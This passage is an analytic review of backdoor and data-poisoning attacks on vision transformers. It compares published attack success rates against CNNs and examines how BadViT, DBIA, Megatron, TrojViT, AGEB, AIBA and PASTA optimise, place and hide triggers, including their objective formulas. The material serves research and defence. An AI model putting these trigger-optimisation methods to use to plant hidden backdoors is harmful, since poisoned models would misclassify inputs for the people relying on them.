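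However, the constraints don't explain the whole loss. TrojViT changed only 213 weights and kept clean accuracy at 79.2%, using a trigger optimised for the ViT. So a bit-flip attack seems to work less well when it isn't adapted to ViTs. The experiments can't show whether an unadapted attack also works less well on a ViT than on a CNN, because they attack only transformers.

The one clearly low ASR in the comparison is 61.4%, for the Hidden Trigger attack. Subramanya and colleagues published the same figure for ViT-Base, but the comparison is supposed to be about DeiT-small, so Zheng and colleagues may have copied the figure instead of measuring it again. The 61.4% also doesn't show that ViTs are harder to attack, because Subramanya and colleagues found an ASR of only 34.8% for the same attack on ResNet-50.

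Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *MEGATRON*, make a similar claim, but their own measurements also vary with the attack. They attacked DeiT models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of German traffic signs called GTSRB, and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. When they aimed to send pictures from every other class to the target, the ASRs were:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
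|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.1% | 97.5% | 98.2% | 96.0% |
| Hidden Trigger | 87.2% | 78.0% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| WaNet | 10.1% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 69.3% |

BadNets worked very well and the Hidden Trigger attack fairly well. Only the WaNet result supports the claim, and another group found the opposite. In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) report an attack success rate of at least 98.3% for WaNet on DeiT, using CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet.

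The backdoor may never have formed in some of Gong and colleagues' models, which had measured attack success rates of 10.1% on CIFAR-10 and 1.7% on CIFAR-100. If the test included pictures that already belonged to the target class, a clean model would have apparent success rates of about 10% and 1%, because each class makes up that share of the test pictures.

The strength of the warp could explain why. Gong and colleagues found that it changed pixel values about two and a half times as much on Tiny ImageNet, where WaNet worked best, as on the other three datasets. They enlarged all pictures to 224 by 224 pixels. A CIFAR picture starts out 32 pixels wide, so a warp that moves each point by a fixed number of pixels would be seven times weaker, relative to the picture, if the attacker applied it after the enlargement than before it.

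Training time may also matter. Karayalçin and colleagues fine-tuned DeiT-S and Swin-S on a poisoned Tiny ImageNet and chose the number of epochs so that each attack reached a sufficiently high ASR, using 5 for BadNets and 20 for WaNet. An experiment that stops early could therefore make WaNet look ineffective on a ViT when the model just needs more time to learn it. The researchers did not fine-tune a CNN in the same way, so this doesn't prove that ViTs learn WaNet's warp more slowly than CNNs.

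### Pre-training, size and other differences

Most of these comparisons use models that differ in more than their architecture, and each difference could affect the ASR.

ViTs are often pre-trained on more data than the CNNs they are compared with. In BackdoorBench, the clean ViT-B/16 reached 77.0% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 57.8% for a ResNet-18. The ViT almost certainly started from pre-trained weights, because one trained only on Tiny ImageNet's 100,000 images would be unlikely to do so well.

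Doan and colleagues offer the best control for differences in pre-training. They pre-trained two ViTs and three CNNs on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet, and fine-tuned them on datasets with a poisoning rate below 10%. One of the CNNs was BiT, a ResNet designed for large-scale pre-training. With BadNets, the ASR on the original ViT was between 1.1 and 1.7 points higher than on BiT on all three datasets. DeiT was less consistent, and on Tiny ImageNet its ASR of 95.8% was below both BiT's 96.9% and ResNet-18's 96.2%. With WaNet, every model had an ASR of more than 98%. ViTs and CNNs with equal pre-training therefore had similar ASRs, but nearly all of these attacks were so successful that a real difference in vulnerability would have been hard to see.

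ViT-Base has more than three times as many weights as ResNet-50, so size could explain its higher ASR. ViT-Small has about 22 million weights, close to ResNet-50's 25 million. In the experiments by Subramanya and colleagues, ViT-Small's mean ASR was 50.9%, lower than ViT-Base's 57.6% but 11 points above ResNet-50's. Among the ResNets, the smaller model had a slightly higher mean. Size therefore doesn't seem to account for most of the gap. With WaNet, however, ViT-Small had a lower ASR than ResNet-50 (27.4% compared with 32.2%).

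DeiT's standard training recipe augments the data with Mixup, which blends pairs of pictures, and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another. The classic ResNet recipe uses neither. A model that has seen many blended pictures may learn to ignore a faint second image, so Mixup could be one reason the DeiT models missed the 2% trace of Hello Kitty. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment on ResNets trained with DeiT's recipe, as Gu, Tresp and Qin did for adversarial patches.

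Data augmentation can also affect the attack. In most of the attacks that Wu and colleagues tracked on a ResNet, the model learned the poisoned images faster than the clean ones. With BadNets it learned them more slowly, and the researchers suspect that its small square trigger does not survive augmentation well. On a ViT, random cropping would also move the square relative to the patch grid, so a trigger placed exactly on one patch might straddle four during training.

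**The strength of the attack.** The experiments by Yuan, Doan and Subramanya and their colleagues all include a patch trigger in a standard poisoning attack, but they differ greatly in how much the model can learn from it:

| Experiment | Poisoned pictures | Training | ASR on the ViT | ASR on the CNN | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, ImageNet | About 128,000 | Fine-tuning, one epoch | 96.3% (DeiT-S) | 94.1% (ResNet-50) | 2.2 points |
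| Doan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Fewer than 5,000 | Fine-tuning | 98.5% (ViT) | 97.1% (BiT) | 1.4 points |
| Subramanya and colleagues, ImageNet | 600 | Last layer only | 69.6% (ViT-Base) | 52.4% (ResNet-50) | 17.2 points |

The gap was large only in the experiment with the fewest poisoned pictures and a frozen network. When all layers are trained on thousands of pictures containing the trigger, a CNN and a ViT can both learn a white square almost perfectly. When only the last layer is trained, the result depends on how strongly the existing features already respond to the trigger, and the ViTs' features seem to give the attacker an advantage. The experiments changed both the number of poisoned pictures and whether the network was frozen, so it isn't possible to tell from them which matters more.

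Chance also affects weak attacks more. Wu and colleagues note that the ASR often varies considerably between runs that poison different randomly selected pictures. On a ResNet, how they selected the pictures made little difference at a poisoning rate of 10% but mattered at 1%. Subramanya and colleagues used a rate of 0.05%, although averaging over ten pairs of classes should even out some of this variation.

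### What the comparisons support together

ViTs appear to be at least as easy to backdoor with small, visible squares as CNNs of similar accuracy or size. The three experiments in the last table support this despite their different designs, as does the comparison between CaiT and PatchConv. The attacker's advantage is usually only a point or two in a strong attack, and it can disappear if the square straddles several patches. In a weak attack it can exceed ten points, so an attacker may need fewer poisoned pictures for a ViT than for a CNN. No experiment has yet tested this directly by gradually lowering the poisoning rate on a matched pair of models.

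For triggers that cover the whole picture, neither architecture is consistently easier to attack. The faint Hello Kitty image worked much better on ResNets, and the low-frequency trigger failed on the available ViTs. WaNet's ASR was higher on ViT-Base than on ResNet-50, but lower on ViT-Small and CaiT. In Doan and colleagues' experiments, it was close to 100% on every model.

BadNets therefore works on ViTs, contrary to the claim that CNN attacks generally fail on them. That claim may be right for particular combinations of trigger strength, training time and model access. A low ASR on a ViT is evidence about the architecture only if the same attack, with the same strength and training, succeeds on a comparable CNN.

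## Triggers optimised to draw attention

A white square works on a ViT, but the model first has to learn from the poisoned pictures that the square matters. An attacker with access to a similar model can try to speed this up by searching for a pattern that receives a lot of attention before any poisoning takes place. Lv, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *DBIA*, did this in what they describe as the first backdoor attack on vision transformers. Yuan and colleagues followed with BadViT, and Gong and colleagues with Megatron. The attacks assume different kinds of access:

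| | BadViT | DBIA | Megatron |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker has | The pre-trained model and part of its training data | The finished model, but none of its training data | Data for the same task and a model of their own |
| What the attacker alters | Training pictures and their labels | A small share of the weights | Training pictures, but not their labels |
| Victim models | DeiT, LeViT | ViT, DeiT, Swin | DeiT, ViT-Small, CaiT |
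| Datasets | ImageNet and three smaller sets | ImageNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB, Tiny ImageNet |
| Main ASR | 100% | 73% to 99.9% | About 96% on DeiT |

### BadViT's two stages

In the first stage, the attacker takes a published ViT and chooses one input patch, by default the one in the top left corner. The attacker fills this patch with random noise, then adjusts its pixels over many training images while keeping the model's weights fixed. This produces a single pattern for all images.

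Let Aₗ(j, k) be the weight that token j gives to patch k in layer l. In a picture with K patches, the mean attention that patch k receives in this layer is

ACₗ = (1/K) Σⱼ Aₗ(j, k)

BadViT looks for the trigger t that makes the sum of these means over all layers as large as possible:

t* = argmaxₜ Σₗ ACₗ

If every token in a 12-layer model spread its attention evenly over 196 patches, a one-patch trigger would receive a mean weight of 0.51% in each layer, and these means would sum to 0.06. The maximum sum is 12, which would require every token in every layer to give all its weight to the trigger.

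For the search itself, Yuan and colleagues use the logarithm of each layer's mean. A small attention weight w barely changes when its score rises slightly, but its logarithm grows at the rate 1 − w, which is close to 1, so the search can make progress even from a pattern that receives hardly any attention. The logarithm also favours patterns that draw attention in every layer. Means of 90% and 10% in two layers have the same sum as 50% and 50%, but the second pair has the larger sum of logarithms.

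This objective doesn't include the target class, which the attacker introduces only in the second stage, by pasting the trigger on some of the training pictures and changing their labels to "bullfrog". The victim then trains the model as usual. Before this training, the models assigned 0.01 to 0.02% of pictures with the trigger to the bullfrog class. After one epoch with a poisoning rate of 10%, the ASR was 100% on all three DeiT and all three LeViT models, and clean accuracy stayed within 1.5 percentage points of its original value. The attack worked on LeViT even though that model applies convolutions before its attention layers, so its tokens can mix the trigger's pixels with those around it.

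### Fewer poisoned pictures

The main advantage of BadViT appears at lower poisoning rates. Yuan and colleagues compared it on DeiT-T with a white square that filled the same patch:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned pictures (approximate) | ASR, BadViT | ASR, white patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 128,000 | 100% | 96.3% |
| 4% | 51,000 | 100% | 95.6% |
| 3% | 38,000 | 100% | 95.3% |
| 2% | 26,000 | 100% | 94.2% |
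| 1% | 13,000 | 100% | 0.02% |
| 0.2% | 2,600 | 95.3% | 0.02% |

BadViT needed about a tenth as many poisoned pictures as the white patch to reach an ASR of about 95%. Even at its lowest poisoning rate, though, the 2,600 poisoned pictures outnumbered the real bullfrog pictures by about two to one.

Reducing the poisoning rate from 10% to 2% lowered the white patch's ASR by only two points, but halving the rate to 1% left no sign of a backdoor, a surprisingly abrupt drop. The single epoch of training could explain much of it. Each poisoned picture passed through the model only once, so at 1% the training may have ended before the model learned the trigger. Two epochs at 1% would pass as many poisoned pictures through the model as one epoch at 2%, although each would appear twice. Yuan and colleagues followed BadViT for ten epochs, during which its ASR stayed at about 100%, but they trained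 with the white patch for only one.

Other experiments also suggest that 13,000 pictures are not too few in general. *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, for example, reports an ASR of 69.6% for BadNets on ViT-Base with only 600 poisoned pictures. Those experiments used a larger model and trained only its last layer, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The BadViT experiment shows that DeiT-T learns the optimised pattern much faster than a white square, but not how few poisoned pictures a white square would need if training continued. The speed still matters because a BadViT attacker can't control how long the victim trains.

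The optimised trigger doesn't have to fill its patch either. With a poisoning rate of 10%, a 4 by 4 pixel pattern in the middle of the patch had an ASR of 99.9%. It covered only 16 of the patch's 256 pixels, so most of the token's input still came from the photograph. The white square that straddled four patches covered more of each one, but had an ASR of only 91.1% on the same model. A strong enough pattern can apparently work even when the token varies from picture to picture.

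### Fainter triggers and other datasets

The full BadViT trigger looks like a small mosaic, which a person could easily spot. Yuan and colleagues therefore made variants that limit the strength of the pattern and blend it into the picture. With a limit of 4/255 on each pixel value, the ASR on DeiT-T was 98.1%, and limits of 32/255 and 64/255 raised it to almost 100%. Other variants limited the overall size of the pattern instead, and their ASR was at least 99.1%.

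It is unclear how faint these triggers are. The published blending formula gives the pattern a weight of 2%. Taken literally, this would shrink a trigger with the 4/255 limit to less than a tenth of one brightness step. Ordinary image files can't store a change that small, so the actual changes were probably larger.

Yuan and colleagues also used the pattern they had optimised on ImageNet to poison three other datasets: CIFAR-10, STL-10 and a set of cats and dogs. They gave DeiT-T a new final layer for each dataset and fine-tuned it for two epochs. Only the pattern transfers, because the attacker still has to poison each new dataset. When the attacker changed the labels, the ASR was 100% on all three.

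In the clean-label version, the attacker pastes the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the target class. When the proportion of poisoned pictures was 0.1, the ASR was 95.7% on CIFAR-10, 96.4% on STL-10 and almost 100% on cats and dogs. This proportion almost certainly refers to the target class and not the whole dataset, because the experiment includes settings up to 1.0, while a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 can alter at most a tenth of the training pictures. The drop in clean accuracy at 1.0, about nine points on CIFAR-10 and almost half on cats and dogs, also fits this reading, since it would occur if the model could no longer recognise target-class pictures without the trigger. A setting of 0.1 would then mean poisoning 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, or 1%.

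The poisoned pictures keep their correct labels in this attack, but the mosaic trigger is still visible. Each picture already shows an object of the right class, so it is less obvious than in a dirty-label attack why the model learns the trigger at all. Yuan and colleagues say self-attention links the trigger to the class. That would fit a trigger that draws attention weight away from the object, but they didn't test a plain patch in the same way.

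### DBIA: a backdoor without the training data

DBIA suits an attacker who can alter a finished model but has none of the data for its task, such as an insider at a website that distributes models. The attacker uses unrelated images instead. Lv and colleagues used 2,000 images from CIFAR-10 to attack ImageNet models, and 2,000 from CIFAR-100 to attack CIFAR-10 models.

Their trigger is a square of 48 by 48 pixels, which covers 4.6% of the picture, or nine times the area of BadViT's. The attacker specifies an ideal attention map G, with a value of 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else, and then adjusts the trigger's pixels to minimise

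Σₙ (M(xₙ) − G)²

where M(xₙ) is the model's attention map for the nth substitute picture with the trigger on it. For ViT and DeiT, Lv and colleagues computed M by attention rollout. Swin has no class token, so they used the weights of its last layer alone.

The attacker gives every substitute picture the target label, so ordinary fine-tuning could teach the model to output that class for everything. The attention term is meant to prevent this by concentrating nearly all the attention on the trigger, so that the model connects the label with the trigger and learns little from the background. To limit the damage further, Lv and colleagues changed at most 6% of the weights, all in the last transformer block, and restricted the size of each change. Clean accuracy fell by 1.1 to 2.9 points.

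They stopped training when the ASR on the substitute pictures exceeded 99%, and then tested the trigger on pictures from the model's real task. The attention ratio in the table is the attention on the trigger divided by the attention on the background:

| Model | Dataset | Attention ratio | ASR on real pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | ImageNet | 7.2 | 79.3% |
| ViT | CIFAR-10 | 4.7 | 99.9% |
| DeiT | ImageNet | 15.2 | 97.4% |
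| DeiT | CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 99.9% |
| Swin | ImageNet | 1.4 | 98.2% |
| Swin | CIFAR-10 | 1.8 | 73.4% |

Swin's ratios come from a different kind of map, so they aren't comparable with the others. Within each model, more attention did not reliably mean a higher ASR. For both ViT and Swin, the ASR was lower on the dataset with the higher ratio. The two tasks differ in other ways, including the number of classes, so this doesn't prove that attention is unimportant, but it does show that the ratio is a poor predictor of success.

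The attack on DeiT also worked when another group tested it. Gong and colleagues ran the published DBIA code with four datasets and measured attack success rates between 96.8% and 100%.

Lv and colleagues also tried their method on two CNNs. A CNN has no attention weights to maximise, so they used maps that estimate afterwards which parts of a picture influenced the output. The ASR was only about 33% on both networks, while clean accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.6% on ResNet-50 and from 71.7% to 53.7% on VGG19. They attribute these results to the poorer quality of such maps. The results are consistent with self-attention being important to DBIA, but they may only mean that the substitute objective was a bad one. Testing a plain square trigger of the same size on the transformers would have been more informative, but Lv and colleagues didn't do this.

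### Megatron: correct labels and an unknown model

In Megatron, the attacker supplies only training images. Someone else labels them and trains the model, and the attacker doesn't know its architecture. Gong and colleagues therefore optimised the trigger on a ViT-Base they had trained for the same task, and then attacked other transformers.

The objective has two parts. A feature-matching term compares the output of the last attention layer for a picture from another class, with the trigger on it, and for a picture of the target class. The attacker adjusts the trigger to bring the two outputs closer together. The attention term is

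Σ (1 − Rᵢ) for patches inside a chosen area + Σ Rᵢ for patches outside it

R is a rollout map that also multiplies the attention weights by the gradient of the target class's score. A patch has a high R only if it receives attention and the target score is sensitive to that attention. Minimising the term raises R inside the chosen area, which contains the trigger and may be somewhat larger, and lowers it elsewhere. Unlike BadViT's objective, this term already depends on the target class.

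The attacker then splits the trigger into eight fainter versions, each emphasising a different part. The attacker creates the poisoned pictures much as in the Hidden Trigger attack, so that they look like normal pictures of the target class. In a test, 50 volunteers tried to identify the poisoned picture in each pair. For about half of the pictures, fewer than 48% of the answers were correct, which is no better than guessing.

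On DeiT, the attack success rate across the four datasets was 96.0% to 96.4% when the aim was to have images from one particular class classified as the target class, and 94.4% to 99.4% when the images could come from any class except the target. On ViT-Small and CaiT, the one-class attack had a success rate of 79% to 92%.

The stated poisoning rates need the same caution as BadViT's clean-label settings. The ASR was 78% to 89% at a rate of 2%, and at least 94% at 10%. Gong and colleagues define the rate as a share of all training images, but each CIFAR-100 class is only 1% of the training set. Either the rates refer to something smaller, such as the target class, or the attacker added several altered copies of each image.

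Megatron is the only one of these attacks with a test that removes the attention term:

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.1% | 48.8% | 42.2% | 48.9% |
| Feature matching only | 92.7% | 93.1% | 89.1% | 90.9% |
| Feature matching and attention | 96.0% | 96.3% | 96.2% | 96.4% |

Feature matching raised the ASR by more than 40 points on every dataset, and the attention term added only 3 to 7 points. In another experiment, Gong and colleagues set the attention term's weight to zero, which should give the same attack as feature matching alone. However, the ASR was between 82.0% and 90.0%, which would put the attention term's contribution at 6 to 14 points. They don't explain why the two results differ. By either estimate, most of the improvement over a random trigger came from making the trigger's features resemble those of the target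 class. The order of the tests may favour feature matching, since they didn't test the attention term alone on images.

### Attention or a strong feature?

BadViT has no feature-matching term, but its trigger may still be a strong adversarial feature that a model could learn quickly even if the attention weights stayed the same. A token's key and value vectors both come from the same pixels, so a pattern that moves the key towards many queries may also produce an unusually large or distinctive value vector. Each layer's output feeds the next, so a pattern that attracts attention in all 12 layers will almost certainly change the features throughout the network. The comparison with a white patch can't show whether attention or features explain the fast learning, because the two patterns differ in both.

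Yuan and colleagues' tests with mismatched triggers suggest that the backdoor depends on more than a high attention weight. They trained DeiT-T with the full BadViT trigger and tested it with the six fainter versions. Although all six came from the same attention objective, the model assigned at most 0.5% of the triggered pictures to the target class. In contrast, a model trained with the 64/255 version responded to the full trigger in 95.7% of cases. The fainter triggers may have attracted less attention in the first model, which would explain part of the failure. Still, the model seems to learn a particular pattern, or at least a minimum strength of it, and not just a shift of attention to the corner.

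Optimised triggers also reduce the amount of poisoned data that an attacker needs on CNNs. In *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks*, Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024) adjusted a trigger to activate a neuron associated with the target class. On CIFAR-100, with a poisoning rate of 0.1%, their attack had an ASR of 96.5%, compared with 1.3% for BadNets. The gap doesn't measure the effect of the trigger alone, because the attackers also controlled the training and updated the trigger and the model in turn. The ASR of BadNets fell abruptly, much as the white patch's did, from 90.4% at a poisoning rate of 3% to 2.6% at 1%. Plain triggers can therefore fail at low poisoning rates where optimised ones succeed on CNNs as well as on transformers.

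A trigger can also stand out in a ViT when it hasn't been optimised to draw attention. In Subramanya and colleagues' Hidden Trigger experiments, a map combining attention with the gradient of a class score highlighted the random square well in test pictures, even though the model had never seen that square in training.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence, in *PASTA*, that a backdoor doesn't need to draw attention. They argue that attention-maximising triggers are easy for people and for tools that inspect attention maps to detect. Their attack instead keeps the attention map of a triggered picture close to that of the clean one. They report that the map changes about 19 times less than with earlier attacks, and that the ASR averages 99.1% with the trigger in any patch. However, a PASTA attacker optimises the model together with the trigger, so the model can adapt to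 a pattern that receives little attention. A BadViT or Megatron attacker can't do this and has to find a pattern that someone else's training will pick up. High attention may still help with that, but no experiment has yet varied the attention on a trigger while keeping its other features equally strong.

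## Choosing the trigger's location from attention maps

An attacker must choose the trigger's location as well as its pattern. In BadViT, Yuan and colleagues put the trigger in the top left corner of every picture by default. A corner usually shows background and gets little attention, so they rely on the pattern to attract it. Three other attacks use a trained ViT to find the location. With TrojViT, the attacker picks the patches that most affect the target class's score. AGEB, an image-erosion attack, alters the pixels with the largest attention gradient, and AIBA puts the trigger in the patches that already receive the most attention.

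The trigger's location could matter in two ways. A backdoor may form more easily when the trigger is in one part of the picture than in another. The backdoor may also work only when the trigger is in the same place as it was during training. TrojViT, AGEB and AIBA concern the first possibility. Most of the evidence on the second comes from PASTA, in which Liu and colleagues moved a trigger around the picture after training.

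### TrojViT and the most salient patches

Zheng and colleagues rank patches by salience. Let L be the loss for the target class, which is low when the model assigns the picture to that class, and let xᵢⱼ be the jth pixel value in patch i. The salience of the patch is

Gᵢ = Σⱼ |∂L / ∂xᵢⱼ|

Each term measures how fast the loss changes when one pixel value changes slightly. Because of the absolute value, a pixel counts equally whether the attacker would have to make it brighter or darker. The attacker puts a piece of the trigger in each of the patches with the highest G. The experiments used one to nine patches.

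Ranking patches by salience can give a different order from ranking them by attention. Salience uses the gradient, which reflects a patch's effect on the output through both its attention weights and its value vector, so a patch with a modest attention weight can still rank near the top. But the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the pixels. TrojViT's trigger is clearly visible, so the patches where a tiny change has the most effect may not be the ones where a large change helps the attack most.

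The formula ranks the patches of a single picture, but when the attacker later changes the model's weights, the algorithm applies one trigger at one set of positions to a whole batch of pictures. The positions therefore seem to be the same for every picture, as in BadViT.

With the positions fixed, the attacker optimises the pixels to minimise what Zheng and colleagues call the attention-target loss:

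L + λ Σₗ (−log Sₗ)

Here, Sₗ is the total attention weight that all tokens, in all heads of layer l, give to the trigger's patches. The first term, which BadViT lacks, makes the pattern push the model towards the target class. The second term falls as the trigger attracts more attention, much as in BadViT's objective. λ sets the balance between the two terms, and the attack worked best with λ = 1.

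The two terms can conflict, because a change that attracts more attention may make the target class less likely. When their gradients oppose each other, the attacker removes the part of the attention gradient that works against the target class. The attacker then writes the backdoor into a small number of the model's stored weights, using a few hundred ordinary pictures and none of the original training data.

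TrojViT had an ASR of 99.96% against DeiT-small on ImageNet. Zheng and colleagues also attacked ViT-Base, a Swin model and two other sizes of DeiT, on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The ASR was at least 98.7% in every case, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.7 percentage points.

To show that location matters, they compared two square triggers at different positions, which had attack success rates (ASRs) of 89.6% and 94.7%. That gap comes from a single pair of positions. When they divided a trigger into pieces and put each piece in a selected patch, the ASR was 99.9%. They say the two squares would have performed about equally on a CNN, because convolutions extract local information, but they don't measure this.

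The 99.9% figure reflects other changes besides the trigger's location. Another experiment on DeiT-small adds the parts of the attack one at a time. The unattacked model had a clean accuracy of 79.5%.

| Version of the attack | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary square trigger | 75.0% | 94.7% |
| Trigger divided among selected patches | 77.5% | 96.8% |
| Attention term added | 79.2% | 99.98% |
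| Fewer weights changed | 79.2% | 99.96% |

Dividing the trigger among the selected patches raised the ASR by 2.2 points and clean accuracy by 2.5. But this step both put the pieces in salient places and aligned them with the patch grid. Testing the effect of the ranking alone would have required putting the same pieces in randomly chosen patches, or in the least salient ones. There was also little room for a better location to raise the ASR, because a trigger in just one patch already achieved 99.2%.

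Before the attacker changed any weights, the optimised pattern already sent 31.2% of ImageNet pictures to the target class on DeiT-small, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. The figure was 39.0% on DeiT-tiny and between 6% and 7% on the three larger models. TrojViT therefore starts from something close to an adversarial patch, which makes it harder to attribute its success to the choice of location.

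### Eroding the pixels with a large attention gradient

In TrojViT, the trigger is a visible pattern in a few patches. *Backdoor Attack Against Vision Transformers via Attention Gradient-Based Image Erosion* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces AGEB, an attack whose trigger is meant to be hard for people to notice and impossible for a defender to remove by covering one patch. AGEB changes many pixels slightly, and which pixels it changes depends on the picture.

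The attacker starts with the last attention layer of a pre-trained ViT and calculates

G = (∂L / ∂A) × (∂A / ∂e)

where e is an attention score before the softmax and A is the resulting weight. The first factor says how much the loss depends on the weight. The second is the softmax rate A(1 − A), which almost vanishes for a token with very little attention. The product is therefore largest where a patch has a fair share of the attention and the prediction depends on it. Guo and colleagues write the formula for individual pixels, although a ViT computes attention scores for tokens, and they don't explain how they get from one to the other.

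In this dirty-label attack, the attacker then erodes the pixels with the largest gradients. Erosion replaces each colour value with the lowest value in a small neighbourhood, so dark areas grow a little and thin bright lines disappear. The attacker mixes the eroded picture with the original, adds a small constant signal, and adjusts brightness and saturation to hide the change.

The attacker only publishes the poisoned dataset and does not need to know which model the victim will train. Guo and colleagues assume that different ViTs attend to similar parts of the same picture, and that gradients from one model can therefore be used to find suitable pixels for another. To use the backdoor, the attacker has to repeat this calculation for each new picture.

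They tested the attack on ViT-Base, DeiT-tiny and DeiT-small, using CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Imagenette (a set of ten ImageNet classes). The attack success rate was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Clean accuracy barely changed on CIFAR-10, but fell by up to 2.6 points on GTSRB and 1.3 points on Imagenette.

Unlike Zheng and colleagues, Guo and colleagues did test random locations. They compared pixels with large gradients and randomly chosen pixels in three versions of the attack on DeiT-small:

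| Version of the attack | ASR, large-gradient pixels | ASR, random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion alone | 70.3% | 78.0% |
| With the constant signal | 89.3% | 91.6% |
| With the signal and mixing | 94.8% | 90.5% |

In the paper's table, choosing pixels at random gave a higher ASR than choosing them by gradient in two of the three versions of the attack, and with erosion alone it also preserved 1.7 points more clean accuracy. Choosing by gradient gave a higher ASR only in the complete attack, by 4.3 points, although the paper's text says it significantly outperforms random choice.

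That lead may be within the normal variation between training runs. When Guo and colleagues applied the erosion once, twice and three times, the ASR was 94.8%, 88.7% and 95.9%. Nothing in the method explains why two rounds should be worse than one or three. If the ASR can vary by six or seven points like this, we can't conclude from a single four-point gap that the gradient helps.

The constant signal made a larger difference than the choice of pixels. Adding it raised the ASR by 19 points with gradient selection and by 14 points with random selection. By default, the attack alters the top 40% of pixels, an area equal to about 78 of the 196 patches, so the location is not very specific. Much of the attack's success may come from a faint, widespread shift in the image that the model could learn almost wherever it was placed.

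### Hiding the trigger where the model already looks

BadViT and TrojViT both leave a bright spot on the attention map, often in an odd place. *Attention-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wang, Wang and Jing, 2025) introduces AIBA, an attack that avoids this by putting the trigger where the map is already bright.

For each picture, the attacker computes an attention rollout map for the class token and selects the 24 patches with the most weight, about 12% of the picture. The attacker then adds the same faint, patch-sized pattern to all 24, changing no pixel value by more than 4 steps out of 255. In a photograph of a dog, the trigger would mostly lie on the dog, and it would move if the dog were elsewhere in the picture.

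The attacker controls the whole training process and alternates between improving the pattern and training the model on it. The objective for the pattern has only a target-class term. Wang and colleagues left out an attention term because they found that maximising attention distorts the attention map. They expected the trigger to receive enough attention anyway because of its location.

On DeiT-Base and ImageNet, AIBA had an ASR of 99.97% and reduced clean accuracy from 81.8% to 81.5%. To measure how much an attack disturbs the attention map, Wang and colleagues added up the absolute changes in all patches and averaged the totals over the test pictures. If the weights in each map add up to 1, half of this score is the share of attention that has moved from some patches to others:

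| Attack | Change in the map | Share of attention moved |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 0.011 | 0.6% |
| AIBA | 0.078 | 3.9% |
| BadNets | 0.091 | 4.6% |
| TrojViT | 0.399 | 20.0% |
| BadViT | 0.417 | 20.9% |
| DBIA | 0.503 | 25.2% |

AIBA shifted far less attention than the three attacks that optimise for attention. But BadNets, which pastes on an ordinary trigger without searching for a location, came close to AIBA. Most of the difference between AIBA and BadViT may therefore arise because AIBA has no attention objective. WaNet disturbed the attention map least by this measure, although AIBA did better on two other scores, which compare the maps as images.

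Choosing patches by attention may not be necessary for a high ASR either. AIBA reached 99.76% with only four patches, and 99.82% when the limit on pixel changes was 2 steps instead of 4. The main experiments don't include randomly chosen patches, which might work just as well because the model and the pattern adapt to each other during training. PASTA, which also optimises the two together, works without following the attention map.

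An attention map may look normal even when attention is not, because rollout averages the heads in each layer. *DetectViT* (2026) reports that faint triggers spread over an image make heads respond differently from one another, which averaging could hide.

*Vision Transformers Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, a thesis, gives somewhat better support for using attention. It studied how to poison DeiT when the attacker may alter only a few patches per picture. Limiting the number of patches reduced the success rate more than limiting the number of poisoned pictures. Choosing the patches by attention rollout made up for some of the loss, but choosing which pictures to poison by the size of their gradients helped more. Attention may therefore help when the attacker can change very little. A strong trigger doesn't need a location that receives much attention, since BadViT succeeded with a fixed corner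 patch.

### Moving the trigger after training

At test time, all these attacks put the trigger in the same place as during training, or the same kind of place. To see what happens when it appears elsewhere, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT on ImageNet with a trigger in one patch, then tested the same trigger in each of the 196 patches and averaged the attack success rates.

They either pasted the trigger, replacing the patch's pixels, or superimposed it, adding a faint pattern to the pixels so that the photograph remained visible underneath. They measured the strength of a pattern by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a pattern with a norm of 1 spread evenly over the 768 values in a patch changes each value by about 9 on a 0-to-255 scale.

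When the training trigger was in the centre, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 99.3% over all locations for a pasted pattern with a norm of 20 and 79.8% for a superimposed pattern with a norm of 1. In a small CNN trained on CIFAR-10, the ASR averaged about 10% for both types of trigger, whether the training trigger was in the centre or the top left corner.

Liu and colleagues attribute the ViT's result to self-attention, and there is good reason to expect that result. A ViT multiplies every patch by the same embedding matrix, so a pasted trigger produces the same 768 numbers in any patch. When a trigger is superimposed, the patch's embedding is the sum of the photograph's embedding and the pattern's, and the pattern's part is the same in every patch. Self-attention then compares tokens by their content. Only the position embedding encodes where the trigger is, and a strong pattern can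 outweigh it.

This explanation depends on the shared embedding as much as on attention. ResMLP also has a shared embedding, but its mixing weights are the same for every input. If moving the trigger weakened the attack much more in ResMLP than in a ViT of similar accuracy, attention would be the likely cause of the difference. Liu and colleagues did not run this test.

A stronger trigger pattern worked in more places. With a superimposed trigger in the centre, raising the norm from 0.5 to 4 increased the mean ASR from 67.0% to 98.9%. This fits the idea that the pattern competes with the position embedding, which has a fixed size. It also means that the attacker has to make the trigger more visible for it to work in more places, at least when training with a single location.

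A trigger learned in the centre was much less effective in the four corner patches. For the pasted trigger, the loss must have been moderate, because its mean ASR over all 196 patches was 99.3%. Even if every failure was in the corners, its average ASR there would still be about 66%. The faint trigger's mean was 20 percentage points below 100%, and the corners can account for at most 2 of those points, so it must also have failed fairly often elsewhere.

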